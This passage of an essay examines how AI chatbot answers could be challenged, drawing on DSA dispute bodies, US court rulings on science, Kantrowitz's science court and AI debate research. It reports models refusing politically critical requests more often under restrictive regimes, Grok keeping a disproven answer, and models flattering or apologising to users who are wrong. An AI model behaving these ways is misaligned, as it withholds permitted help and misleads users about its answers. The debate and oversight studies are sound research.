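Missing records already limit the work of European dispute bodies. In 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and ruled for the user by default, without determining who was right. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for such a body, also identify poor information-sharing as a limit. An AI company could avoid this problem by saving the question, the answer, the model version and the pages the model retrieved. Users would need some control over who sees this record, because questions to a chatbot can be very private.

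Even a complete record goes out of date, as the early death tolls from Minab did. A reviewer would have to decide separately whether the model made a mistake on the evidence available at the time and whether the answer needs updating now. Courts are reluctant to reopen a case when new facts emerge because people need to rely on judgments, but it would make no sense to protect an explanation of a news event in the same way.

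The model may also have changed by the time a ruling arrives. After a 65-day wait, a tribunal could be correcting software the company no longer offers. Correcting one reply also leaves the model's other replies as they were.

A court's few decisions influence many others through precedent. Darmon and Reed think the Oversight Board failed largely because its rulings set little precedent, applying only to posts with "identical content with parallel context". They expect rulings on a model's behaviour to have a wider effect, because a company can train the model on the written opinions. They cite research suggesting that models can apply a principle learned from a few good examples to quite different cases. This is plausible for a ruling such as "don't present a value judgement as a finding", but much less so for a ruling that a particular clip came from Minab, because that ruling gives the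 model almost no information about the next clip.

Public questions to chatbots on X alone number more than a million, so no tribunal could hear more than a tiny share of the disputes. Appeals against platforms' moderation decisions show how the work might be divided between internal and outside review. The European Commission says that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Outside bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, so nearly all the corrections came from quick internal reviews. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a review by a different model or by staff, since the same model may repeat its mistake.

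Audits can find errors that nobody appeals. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. The models refused 34% of politically critical requests that involved countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026). A single user who was refused could not have seen that pattern. But the companies don't have to act on the study. Karissa Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) presents the study as part of the Board's attempt to extend its influence beyond Meta.

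### Making answers contestable

Much of what is useful about appeals doesn't require a court. One such feature is contestability, which means that people can in practice challenge an answer and get it corrected. In *Legible Machines, Contestable Truths*, Shin argues that AI fact-checking must be contestable to be legitimate, and that explanations alone are not enough. The Minab exchange supports this, since users could dispute Grok's reasons but had no way to get the answer corrected.

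Chatbot users have few formal ways to object. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel complains that the document Anthropic published to guide Claude gives users no appeal, remedy or outside review. Nossel, who sits on the Oversight Board, wants people to be able to challenge unexplained refusals and patterns of error as well as single harmful answers. Reviewing patterns would help with contested claims, where a slant may be visible only across many replies.

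Scholars disagree about whether the reviewer should work inside the AI company. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want an independent body with secure funding, fixed terms for its members, outside standards and published reasons. They are members of the Board, so their proposal resembles their own institution. Darmon and Reed would put full-time judges inside the company, because understanding a model takes technical skill and only the company can retrain it.

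Their argument is reasonable for rules about a model's character but weaker for factual claims. A fact-checker can compare a quotation with its source without any access to the model, and the company can retrain the model afterwards. An outside reviewer also has less reason to protect the company, although independence is a matter of degree. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* describes how the Board still depends on new money from the company it reviews. The Board rebuked Meta in 2025 for "hastily" dismantling its US fact-checking operation but had no power to reverse that decision.

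Making answers easier to challenge also makes it easier to waste reviewers' time. Campaigns could file thousands of complaints against an accurate answer about vaccines, much as a Telegram channel urged its subscribers to vote down a note on X. Jackson had a similar worry about prisoners' petitions. Federal district courts received 541 of them in 1952, and only 1.8% of petitioners succeeded that year. He thought judges who had to search through many petitions without merit might decide that the few good ones weren't worth finding.

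Jackson's remedy was for fellow judges to require each petition to state the facts behind it, list earlier attempts and identify any new evidence. A complaint form for chatbots could have users identify the wrong sentence, cite a source that shows the error and say whether anyone has already raised the point. The user who compared the two Minab videos could have filled it in within a minute.

Jackson also distinguished between ending a case and settling the question behind it. When the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, the lower court's judgment stands for the people involved, but the refusal sets no precedent. A platform could likewise close a complaint about one reply, publish its reasons, and leave the claim open to challenge by anyone who brings better evidence.

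## What happened when courts judged scientific disputes

A platform can close a complaint about one reply and leave the underlying claim open, but courts often have to rule before the science is settled. A family that blames a drug for a child's birth defect is owed a judgment even if toxicologists want another ten years of data. American judges have spent a century working out whose view of the science should count in court, and their answer has changed over that time.

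### From Frye to Daubert to Joiner

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against James Frye, a murder defendant who wanted the jury to hear about an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The court held that, to be admitted as evidence, a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

A judge who applies the Frye test only has to find out what the relevant scientists think of a technique, not understand it. That gives scientists most of the power, but the judge still decides which field is relevant. Lie detectors, for example, may be generally accepted among professional examiners but not among psychologists. The test also excludes sound new methods until most of a field accepts them.

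In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced Frye in federal courts, although some states, including New York, still use it. Two children had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and found none linking the drug to birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. Lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists didn't generally accept the experts' approach.

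The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the experts' reasoning was reliable. A judge should consider whether the theory can be tested or has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results and what standards govern its use. General acceptance became one consideration among several. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". The change didn't help the families, because the appeals court excluded their experts again in 1995.

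In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court decided how closely appeals courts should review a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician and smoker, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had handled at work. The trial judge thought that the studies his experts cited, some of them on infant mice given huge doses, didn't support their conclusion. An appeals court examined that decision closely and reversed it. The Supreme Court held that the appeals court should have overturned the decision only for an abuse of discretion. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) suggests that this ruling may have mattered even more than *Daubert*.

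Deferring to trial judges makes sense for questions about a particular witness, but less sense for questions like whether a chemical causes cancer, which have the same answer in every courtroom. Under Joiner, one judge can admit an expert's reading of a set of studies, another can exclude it, and both decisions can survive appeal.

These rules govern which expert testimony a jury may hear. They don't let a judge declare a scientific claim true, and the jury can still reject testimony the judge admits. But if a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the plaintiff usually loses, so the decision about what to admit often determines the outcome.

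### Should a jury learn or defer?

*The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?* (1993), by Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, asks whether experts should explain enough of a subject for jurors to reach their own conclusion or give them a conclusion to adopt. Allen and Miller favour the first approach, which they call education. Jurors are supposed to reason their way to a verdict, and when they defer to an expert, they leave part of that reasoning to a witness.

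Their view is attractive, especially when two experts disagree. Jurors who can't follow the argument still have to choose between the witnesses, and will probably go by credentials or confidence, which Goldman considers fallible evidence. But following it would take a lot of time, since no jury could learn in an afternoon what the 99 people who wrote the physics paper Hardwig discusses knew between them.

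Partial education can still be useful. A juror who could never run a drug trial can learn why a study of 130,000 people is usually better evidence about a drug than a study of its chemical structure. The juror would still have to trust the data but would no longer have to rely on someone else to weigh it. A chatbot can offer the same kind of education, and its explanation is more useful if it shows readers which steps they can judge and which they have to accept.

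### Rule 707 and evidence from machines

Suppose a party gives the jury a printout of an AI system's opinion that a vaccine injured a child. Nobody can cross-examine the system, so unless somebody explains how it works, the jury can only defer to the opinion or ignore it.

An expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, which includes the reliability requirements from Daubert. But it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies when AI output comes in without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same requirements. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed something.

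The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. The Justice Department cast the only vote against it. The department later warned of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, and argued that existing rules already covered the problem. A lawyers' association feared the rule would apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts already had a problem, particularly in criminal cases.

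In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided not to put the new version forward yet. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the revised text:

- A party offering AI evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
- In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.
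- The other side would have to get reasonable notice, so that it could prepare a reply.

The draft suggests that judges usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could still get the result admitted by describing how developers trained the system and showing that it rarely errs. This is close to Peters's position that people can trust an opaque tool if others have tested it well enough. The draft also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

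Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. At the committee's expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, panellists had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

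The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Under the draft, a party who calls a video fake must first present evidence that would let a reasonable person conclude that it is. If the party does so, the other side must show that the video is more likely than not genuine. Under this rule, an accusation alone wouldn't have been enough to cast doubt on the authentic photograph of the Minab graves.

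### Intelligent design in Dover

In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), a judge followed the scientific consensus. The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had required biology students to hear a statement saying that Darwin's theory had gaps and referring them to a book on intelligent design, the view that an intelligent designer best explains some features of living things. Eleven parents sued, arguing that the policy promoted religion in a public school.

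Judge John E. Jones III heard roughly six weeks of evidence and ruled for the parents. He found that intelligent design depends on supernatural causes, that scientists had rejected its criticisms of evolution, and that it had produced no peer-reviewed research.

Jones was partly deferring to scientists, since he cited the positions of leading scientific bodies, but he also learned from the trial. Michael Behe, a biochemist who testified for the board, had argued that science couldn't explain how the immune system evolved. The parents' lawyer confronted him with 58 peer-reviewed papers and several books on the subject, and Behe replied that they weren't good enough. A judge can learn something from that exchange without training in immunology. Behe's reply resembles Anderson's example of a person who keeps denying that transitional fossils exist.

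Jones held that intelligent design isn't science, but wrote that its arguments might be true, "a proposition on which the Court takes no position". Jay Wexler, a law professor who agreed that the policy was unconstitutional, argued that Jones shouldn't have decided whether intelligent design is science, because the board's religious purpose was enough to settle the case. Wexler has a point, because the broader ruling lent the court's authority to an answer that philosophers of science still dispute. The board never appealed, because voters had already replaced most of its members.

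### Fluoride and children's IQ

The second ruling went against a regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Many American water systems add fluoride to protect teeth, and the government recommends 0.7 milligrams per litre. In 2016 campaign groups asked the EPA to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride harms the developing brain. The EPA refused and the groups sued. In September 2024, after two trials, Judge Edward Chen found that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre "poses an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children".

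The Toxic Substances Control Act required Chen to review the evidence afresh, without deferring to the EPA, and decide whether the groups had shown that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. They didn't have to show that fluoridated water had lowered any child's IQ. Chen wrote that the finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health", as quoted in National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*.

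The court could find a risk without finding harm largely because of a safety margin. Chen noted that the EPA normally wants exposure to be at least ten times lower than the level at which a substance becomes hazardous. If fluoride in water became hazardous only at 4 milligrams per litre, that margin would limit exposure to 0.4 milligrams per litre, which is below the recommended level of 0.7. A scientist could therefore accept Chen's conclusion about the legal risk while doubting that fluoride at the recommended level does any damage.

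Chen also thought the hazard might begin at a much lower level. According to Legal Newsline's *SF fed judge overstepped in ordering EPA to review fluoride water limits*, he cited an estimate that a child loses one IQ point for every 0.28 milligrams of fluoride per litre of the mother's urine during pregnancy. The American median is 0.8 milligrams per litre.

The science is less one-sided than either camp suggests. Chen relied partly on a review by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, which linked higher fluoride levels to lower IQ. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* reports that the same review called for more research on the levels typical of American water, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics, among others, has questioned its validity. Chen therefore sided with one public body's reading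 of the evidence over another's, rather than simply overruling the experts, and then applied a cautious legal test to it.

He also left the remedy open. The EPA had to respond to the risk, but the order didn't tell it to ban fluoridation.

On 21 May 2026, in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the Ninth Circuit threw out the ruling on procedural grounds. The EPA hadn't asked it to review Chen's scientific findings. The court faulted Chen for taking control of the evidence from the parties. After the first trial he had paused the case for a year and a half to wait for new studies and the toxicology review. Both sides then asked him to decide on the evidence he already had, but he held a second trial instead. The court held that in the American system the parties choose the evidence and the judge decides on what they present. It sent the case back for Chen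 to rule on the first trial's record alone, and to reconsider whether the groups were entitled to sue.

The groups obtained an extension until 18 October 2026 to petition the Supreme Court, the Court's docket in *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) shows. They have also asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling* in tdefender, a newsletter sympathetic to them. They argue that the EPA itself had called the toxicology review "indisputably central" and first raised its objection on appeal.

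A scientist would find the result odd, because careful researchers wait for a major review before giving an opinion, and Chen must now ignore the review he waited for. But the rule exists because a judge who decides what evidence is missing may already have a conclusion in mind. The investigating judges that Darmon and Reed propose for AI companies would not have to ignore such a review, but they would carry that risk of bias.

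The Dover case was easier for a court because Jones could answer much of it by finding out what scientists thought, while Chen had to estimate a risk that scientists were still arguing about. A chatbot has a similar but smaller problem when someone asks whether a court has found that fluoride lowers IQ. "Yes" overstates what Chen decided and leaves out the appeal, but "no, the ruling was overturned" suggests that the appeals judges rejected the science. A good answer would give the legal test and the reason for the reversal in about three sentences.

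### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, thought that scientific facts in public disputes needed their own procedure. In 1967 he complained that governments relied on advisory committees whose members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He proposed separating the inquiry into the facts from the political or moral decision, keeping advocates from judging the facts, and making the results public.

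Few people noticed Kantrowitz's first proposal. In 1975 he proposed the idea again with two additions. The two sides would cross-examine each other, and a standing group of distinguished scientists would act as judges. He called it the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist called it the science court, and the *New York Times* published a drawing of laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Mazur recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that the name caused trouble almost from the start. Mazur, a sociologist who had independently proposed something similar, joined the task force that the Ford administration set up under Kantrowitz in 1976.

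The task force planned a procedure along these lines:

1. Groups with a stake in a dispute apply to argue a side, and the court selects the advocates much as an agency selects contractors.
2. Scientists who are competent but not personally involved serve as judges. Kantrowitz wanted them to come from neighbouring fields, so that they would bring fewer fixed opinions.
3. Each side states its factual claims. Those that both accept go on a list of agreed facts.
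4. The advocates argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other.
5. The judges publish the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of points on which the evidence allows no finding.

Politicians would then decide what to do. In Mazur's example, the judges could say how many cancers a given dose of radiation might cause, but not how many are worth accepting for a given amount of electricity.

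About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic but ended up endorsing a trial of the plan. By January 1977, the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the White House turned to other priorities, and the full trial never happened.

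### What the critics said

Some critics thought nobody could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that even choosing which factual questions are significant usually depends on political judgements. Mazur calls this objection a red herring, because the organisers of later small-scale trials never had serious trouble separating the two. They could ask, for example, whether chemicals leaking at Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, had made residents ill, without asking what anyone should do about it.

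Mazur and Casper are partly addressing different issues. Mazur is right that people can discuss one factual question without settling the policy. Casper is concerned with who picks the question, and an attempt to hold a science court in Minnesota soon showed why that matters.

Other critics doubted that neutral judges existed. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to follow a technical dispute has probably already formed firm views about it. Choosing judges from neighbouring fields helps, but they may miss a flaw that a specialist would see. The law professor Abraham Sofaer objected to the courtroom format, arguing that adversarial procedures are better at ensuring fairness than at finding the truth.

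Finality alarmed people most. Critics mentioned Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984*, and asked whether a little-known scientist could ever challenge a supreme court of science. The task force had tried to allow for doubt by letting judges make no finding, but people tend to quote a ruling without its qualifications. Campaigners count more than 80 communities that have voted to end fluoridation since Chen's cautious fluoride ruling. Many may have had other reasons, but the appeals court can't reverse those votes.

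### The Minnesota power line

In 1977 Minnesota came close to holding a science court. Farmers in the west of the state were fighting a high-voltage power line that would cross their land, and Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one to examine the line's effects on health and safety.

Besides raising health concerns, the farmers asked whether the line was needed and why it should cross farmland. A hearing confined to scientific facts would have left those questions out, and could have led people to assume that the line was justified if it was found safe. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the hearing didn't take place. Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone presented the case in *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (1978) as evidence against the idea of a science court.

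Kantrowitz replied the same year with *In Defense of the Science Court*. According to Jurs, he explained why the Minnesota attempt had failed and named other disputes in which a science court, or even the suggestion of one, had helped. He also argued more broadly that without a public procedure, advice comes from insiders whose politics nobody can cross-examine. This is a good reply to people who think a science court would give scientists power, since scientific advisers already have it, but it doesn't address the farmers' wish for a say in what the dispute was about.

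Mazur had more success with a smaller exercise about power lines in New York. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who warned of health hazards, had testified in the same hearings as their opponents for three years without discussing their disagreements directly. Mazur asked them for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents thought it much improved. Each exchange removed some disagreements caused by loose wording or misreading the other side.

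In all the trials that Mazur describes, few factual disputes were left by the end, and those couldn't be resolved because the data didn't exist. Judges could only have said that the data was missing. Mazur therefore concluded that a science court should drop its judges and keep a referee who helps the two sides write down where they agree and disagree. In 2010, Jurs instead proposed a specialised federal court with expert judges for complex scientific cases. Such a court makes sense for lawsuits because somebody has to decide them, whereas a public argument about power lines can remain unresolved.

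Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be prodded. A company whose product is selling well, or a campaign whose claim is spreading, has little to gain from a careful comparison of the evidence.

### Two models before a judge

An AI model will generate arguments for either side of a question on request. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this ability to supervise systems that have more knowledge than the people checking them. Two models take opposite sides of a question and respond to each other in turn, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the models for winning.

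The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A judge who can't check a long argument may still be able to check one step of it, and each model has an incentive to find the step where its opponent goes wrong. In the Minab exchange, a user had to find the mismatch in Grok's answer. A rival model rewarded for refuting Grok would have had a strong incentive to point it out.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, while others heard a single adviser argue for one side. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over the single adviser, depending on the topic. On COVID-19, the gain was as high as 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs. Sceptics who had started out wrong also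 moved towards the accurate view, but by 4.7% at most. A second study replaced the human judges with AI ones. AI judges that imitated people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans and 69.8% for AI judges without such a persona.

These results are encouraging, but debate helped least in the cases where a platform would most want it to. The comparison also favors debate, because an adviser assigned to one side sometimes has to defend a falsehood, whereas a normal chatbot is at least supposed to give the right answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether a debate would work better than simply asking a good model.

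Kenton, Siegel and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used weaker models as judges. Debate again beat a single assigned adviser. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

The largest gains come from an earlier experiment of that kind, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Debaters could quote the story and judges could see which quotations were genuine, but few contested claims come with a single text that contains the answer.

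All of these studies need an answer key to score the judges, so they show how debate works only on claims where the researchers already know the answer. That excludes questions like the effect of 0.7 milligrams of fluoride. Two debaters may also share a mistake, particularly if they are copies of one model, and then neither will point it out. Human adversaries such as Becker, Marino and their opponents had at least done different research.

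Mazur's proposal might suit models better than a contest would. Two models could argue over a claim until they had a list of statements they agree on and a shorter list they still dispute, with the evidence that would change each model's answer. People could check the agreed list for shared errors, and nobody would have to declare a winner on the disputed one.

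## The case for giving no one the final say

Mazur's referee helps two sides list what they still dispute and then leaves those points open. Two views support treating every contested claim this way. On the first, people should judge for themselves, so a model should supply only the evidence and the strongest case for each side. On the second, a claim deserves belief only while it stays open to challenge, so no model, expert or court may settle it permanently.

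The two views disagree about how a model should answer a question like whether thimerosal is safe at vaccine doses. If readers must judge for themselves, the model should not simply answer yes. If the claim only has to stay open to challenge, the model may answer yes, as long as anyone who finds a mistake can get it corrected.

### Mill on infallibility

The view about knowledge owes most to *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He thought people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false assume they can't be wrong. The opinion may be true, as Marshall and Warren's unpopular view of ulcers was. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it tend to forget why they believe the truth.

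Mill thought people could presume that an opinion is true if nobody has refuted it despite having every chance to, but he objected to assuming that it is true in order to stop anyone from trying.

Surviving serious criticism can make a claim much more likely to be true. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each serious attempt to refute it has a 50% chance of succeeding if the claim is false and no chance if it is true. If the attempts are independent, a claim that survives one is 67% likely to be true, and a claim that survives five is 97% likely, though no number of attempts would bring it to 100%. The probability stays at 50% if nobody tests the claim. It also stays there if critics have to keep quiet, because they would be silent whether the claim was true or false.

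The calculation holds only if criticism tends to expose errors, and it may not. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes two ways open debate can fail. A persuasive minority can talk the majority out of a true belief, or a mistaken majority can emerge from the debate better able to defend its mistake. In both cases, people will think free speech has worked. A thousand reposts of an attack on vaccines therefore add nothing to the calculation unless at least one contains a test the vaccines could have failed.

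### Rauch's two rules

Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, turned this line of thought into two rules in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993). The first is that no one gets the final say. People may call a claim knowledge only if someone could in principle show it to be wrong, and only as long as it withstands attempts to do so. The second is that no one has personal authority. A check counts only if it would give the same result no matter who carried it out.

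The second rule excludes both "Grok says so" and "I'm a toxicologist, so trust me" as reasons for calling something knowledge. On Rauch's view, the consensus on thimerosal counts as knowledge because different teams could look for harm, and several did. This conflicts only partly with Hardwig, who treats experts as the final court of appeal, since Rauch is saying who may challenge a claim and Hardwig is saying who can tell whether the challenge is any good.

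Neither rule makes every reader's opinion equally good. Rauch thinks people may believe and say what they like, but have no right to have their beliefs treated as knowledge. Families in Dover were free to believe in intelligent design, but that didn't entitle them to have it taught in biology lessons. Similarly, a reader who rejects the thimerosal studies after an evening of browsing can object and deserves a reply. If the objection fails, the studies are still much better evidence than the reader's opinion.

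A model could follow both rules and still give plain verdicts. It would have to point to evidence that others can check, and change its answer when checking shows it is wrong. Grok linked to the NBC broadcast about Peshawar, but didn't change its answer when checking showed it was wrong.

### Many intermediaries or one filter

Somebody has to challenge claims, and most readers don't have time. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that this work should fall to knowledge intermediaries, the people and organisations that carry findings from researchers to the public, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups. The paper defends them against what it calls a techno-legal approach, in which legislators act against misinformation and AI software enforces the rules by deleting posts or making them harder to find.

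Designers of software that removes misinformation face a circular problem. To know that the removed posts are misinformation, they need to know that the software selects posts reliably, which they can't know without knowing that the removed posts are misinformation. They could compare its decisions with an expert consensus, but few political disputes depend on facts that experts regard as permanently settled. The philosopher Peter Vickers lists 30 such facts, including that the Sun is a star. Software could get all 30 right and still misjudge new rumours about vaccines.

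Some disputes do get resolved, and testers can then score the software's old decisions on them, so the circularity is slightly less serious than it sounds. But that takes time, and the easiest questions tend to get resolved first.

The paper's main example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has received about one report of a death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The phrase still misleads, because a death after vaccination may have had another cause, and people don't usually hold other things to such a strict standard of safety. Software that looks for the typical features of misinformation may miss a calmly worded version of the claim and delete an accurate post that sounds alarmed. A local journalist who knows why listeners distrust the health service can answer the worry behind the phrase, whereas deleting the phrase leaves the worry unanswered and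 may convince people that the debate is rigged against them.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* also acknowledges a "symmetry problem," in which bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win an audience's trust. It concedes that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart and argues that pretending to have one would be worse.

That is a big concession, because if nobody can reliably tell good intermediaries from bad ones, it is hard to show that competition between them spreads more truth than a filter would. The paper has no figures to settle this. It makes a better case that competition helps correct mistakes. One newspaper can expose another's error, but a filter that removes an accurate post also removes the evidence of its mistake.

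Rivals provide less of that protection if they all check their stories with the same chatbot. The paper's argument allows for a chatbot that is one more fallible intermediary among many. Its warning would apply if the others came to depend on the chatbot, or if Narayanan's "truth oracle" replaced them.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies have written parts of both views into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge from it could affect society far more than the same nudge from one person.

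Anthropic wants Claude to discuss political subjects in neutral terms, avoid volunteering its opinions on them, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Claude should also try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to leave everything to the reader. Claude may say that a claim is false. It should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and its confidence should follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies take a different position. This goes further than the expert view would allow, because Claude can judge the experts as well as report what they say. Anthropic calls giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It also accepts that people may rely on a model as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, as long as their trust depends on how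 reliable the model is.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. One of the new version's five core values, human agency, includes helping users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should still answer objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear.

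*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about the Supreme Court's decision on deference to agencies. A good answer explains the views of the decision's supporters and critics, while a bad one reports that the conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. thezvi complains that many of the new examples are too easy to help with hard cases. This one is easy because both sides have a respectable argument, and it gives no guidance for disputes where one side has nearly all the evidence.

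*On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that OpenAI's first Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read literally, that would discourage a model from correcting someone who got the facts about thimerosal wrong. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the defaults in the February 2025 version, which included an objective point of view and a willingness to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI also encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda", in a statement from that time reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025).

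OpenAI lets both users and app developers turn off balance in its models' answers. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, do the same, and mentions debate practice as a reason to do it. This is harmless when the reader knows about it, but someone who asks a company's chatbot about a contested claim may not know what instructions the company gave it.

The written rules also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always follow them. When OpenAI tested how often its models complied with the Model Spec, GPT-4o scored 72% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Those scores cover all the rules, so they don't show how often an answer on a contested topic was balanced. Some topics also involve the developer's own interests. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*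 describes a critique that raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to users who want to compare it with competitors.

### When balance becomes false balance

Balance is false when it makes the evidence look more evenly divided than it is. A reply on thimerosal would do this if it gave the retired chemist's newsletter as much space as the large studies. Giving the strongest case for each side can make the problem worse, because a model may write a better argument for a false claim than the claim's own supporters have. So readers need to know both how convincing each case sounds and how well it has held up against criticism.

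A model can avoid much of this by separating facts from values, as in the review of the clinic's vaccine question. If there is strong evidence that a vaccine is safe, the model should say so. If the reader asks whether the government should make the vaccine compulsory, the model should set out several positions and leave the choice to the reader. If a factual question is still open, such as the effect of fluoride at the recommended level, the model should describe the disagreement.

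The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as settled, as a model would have done if it had presented the first death toll from Minab as final. No formula can determine exactly when a dispute is over. But if a model explains why it answered one part of a question plainly and gave several views on another, a reader who disagrees with that choice can challenge its reasons.

### How models respond to disagreement

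Letting users challenge an answer does little good if the model handles challenges badly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) tested how 14 models respond to objections. The researchers wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each model answered, a scripted user objected. The six types of objection, which included disputing the facts and disputing the model's right to give advice, each had mild, medium and strong versions. This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies, which another AI model sorted into categories.

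| What happened to the original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| The model kept it | 65.0% |
| The model softened or adjusted it | 18.4% |
| The model dropped it | 15.1% |
| The model replaced it with another | 1.5% |

The objections contained no new evidence. The script used the strong version of one, "That's completely false", whether or not the answer was correct. About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so the user was nearly always wrong to object to them.

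The models were polite even when they didn't change their claims. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85.1% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. They explicitly apologised in about a third of replies, but kept the original claim in 58.7% of those. In one exchange, a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replied that the user was right, repeated that it fell in 1989 and apologised for the error. Someone skimming that reply could easily think the model had changed the date.

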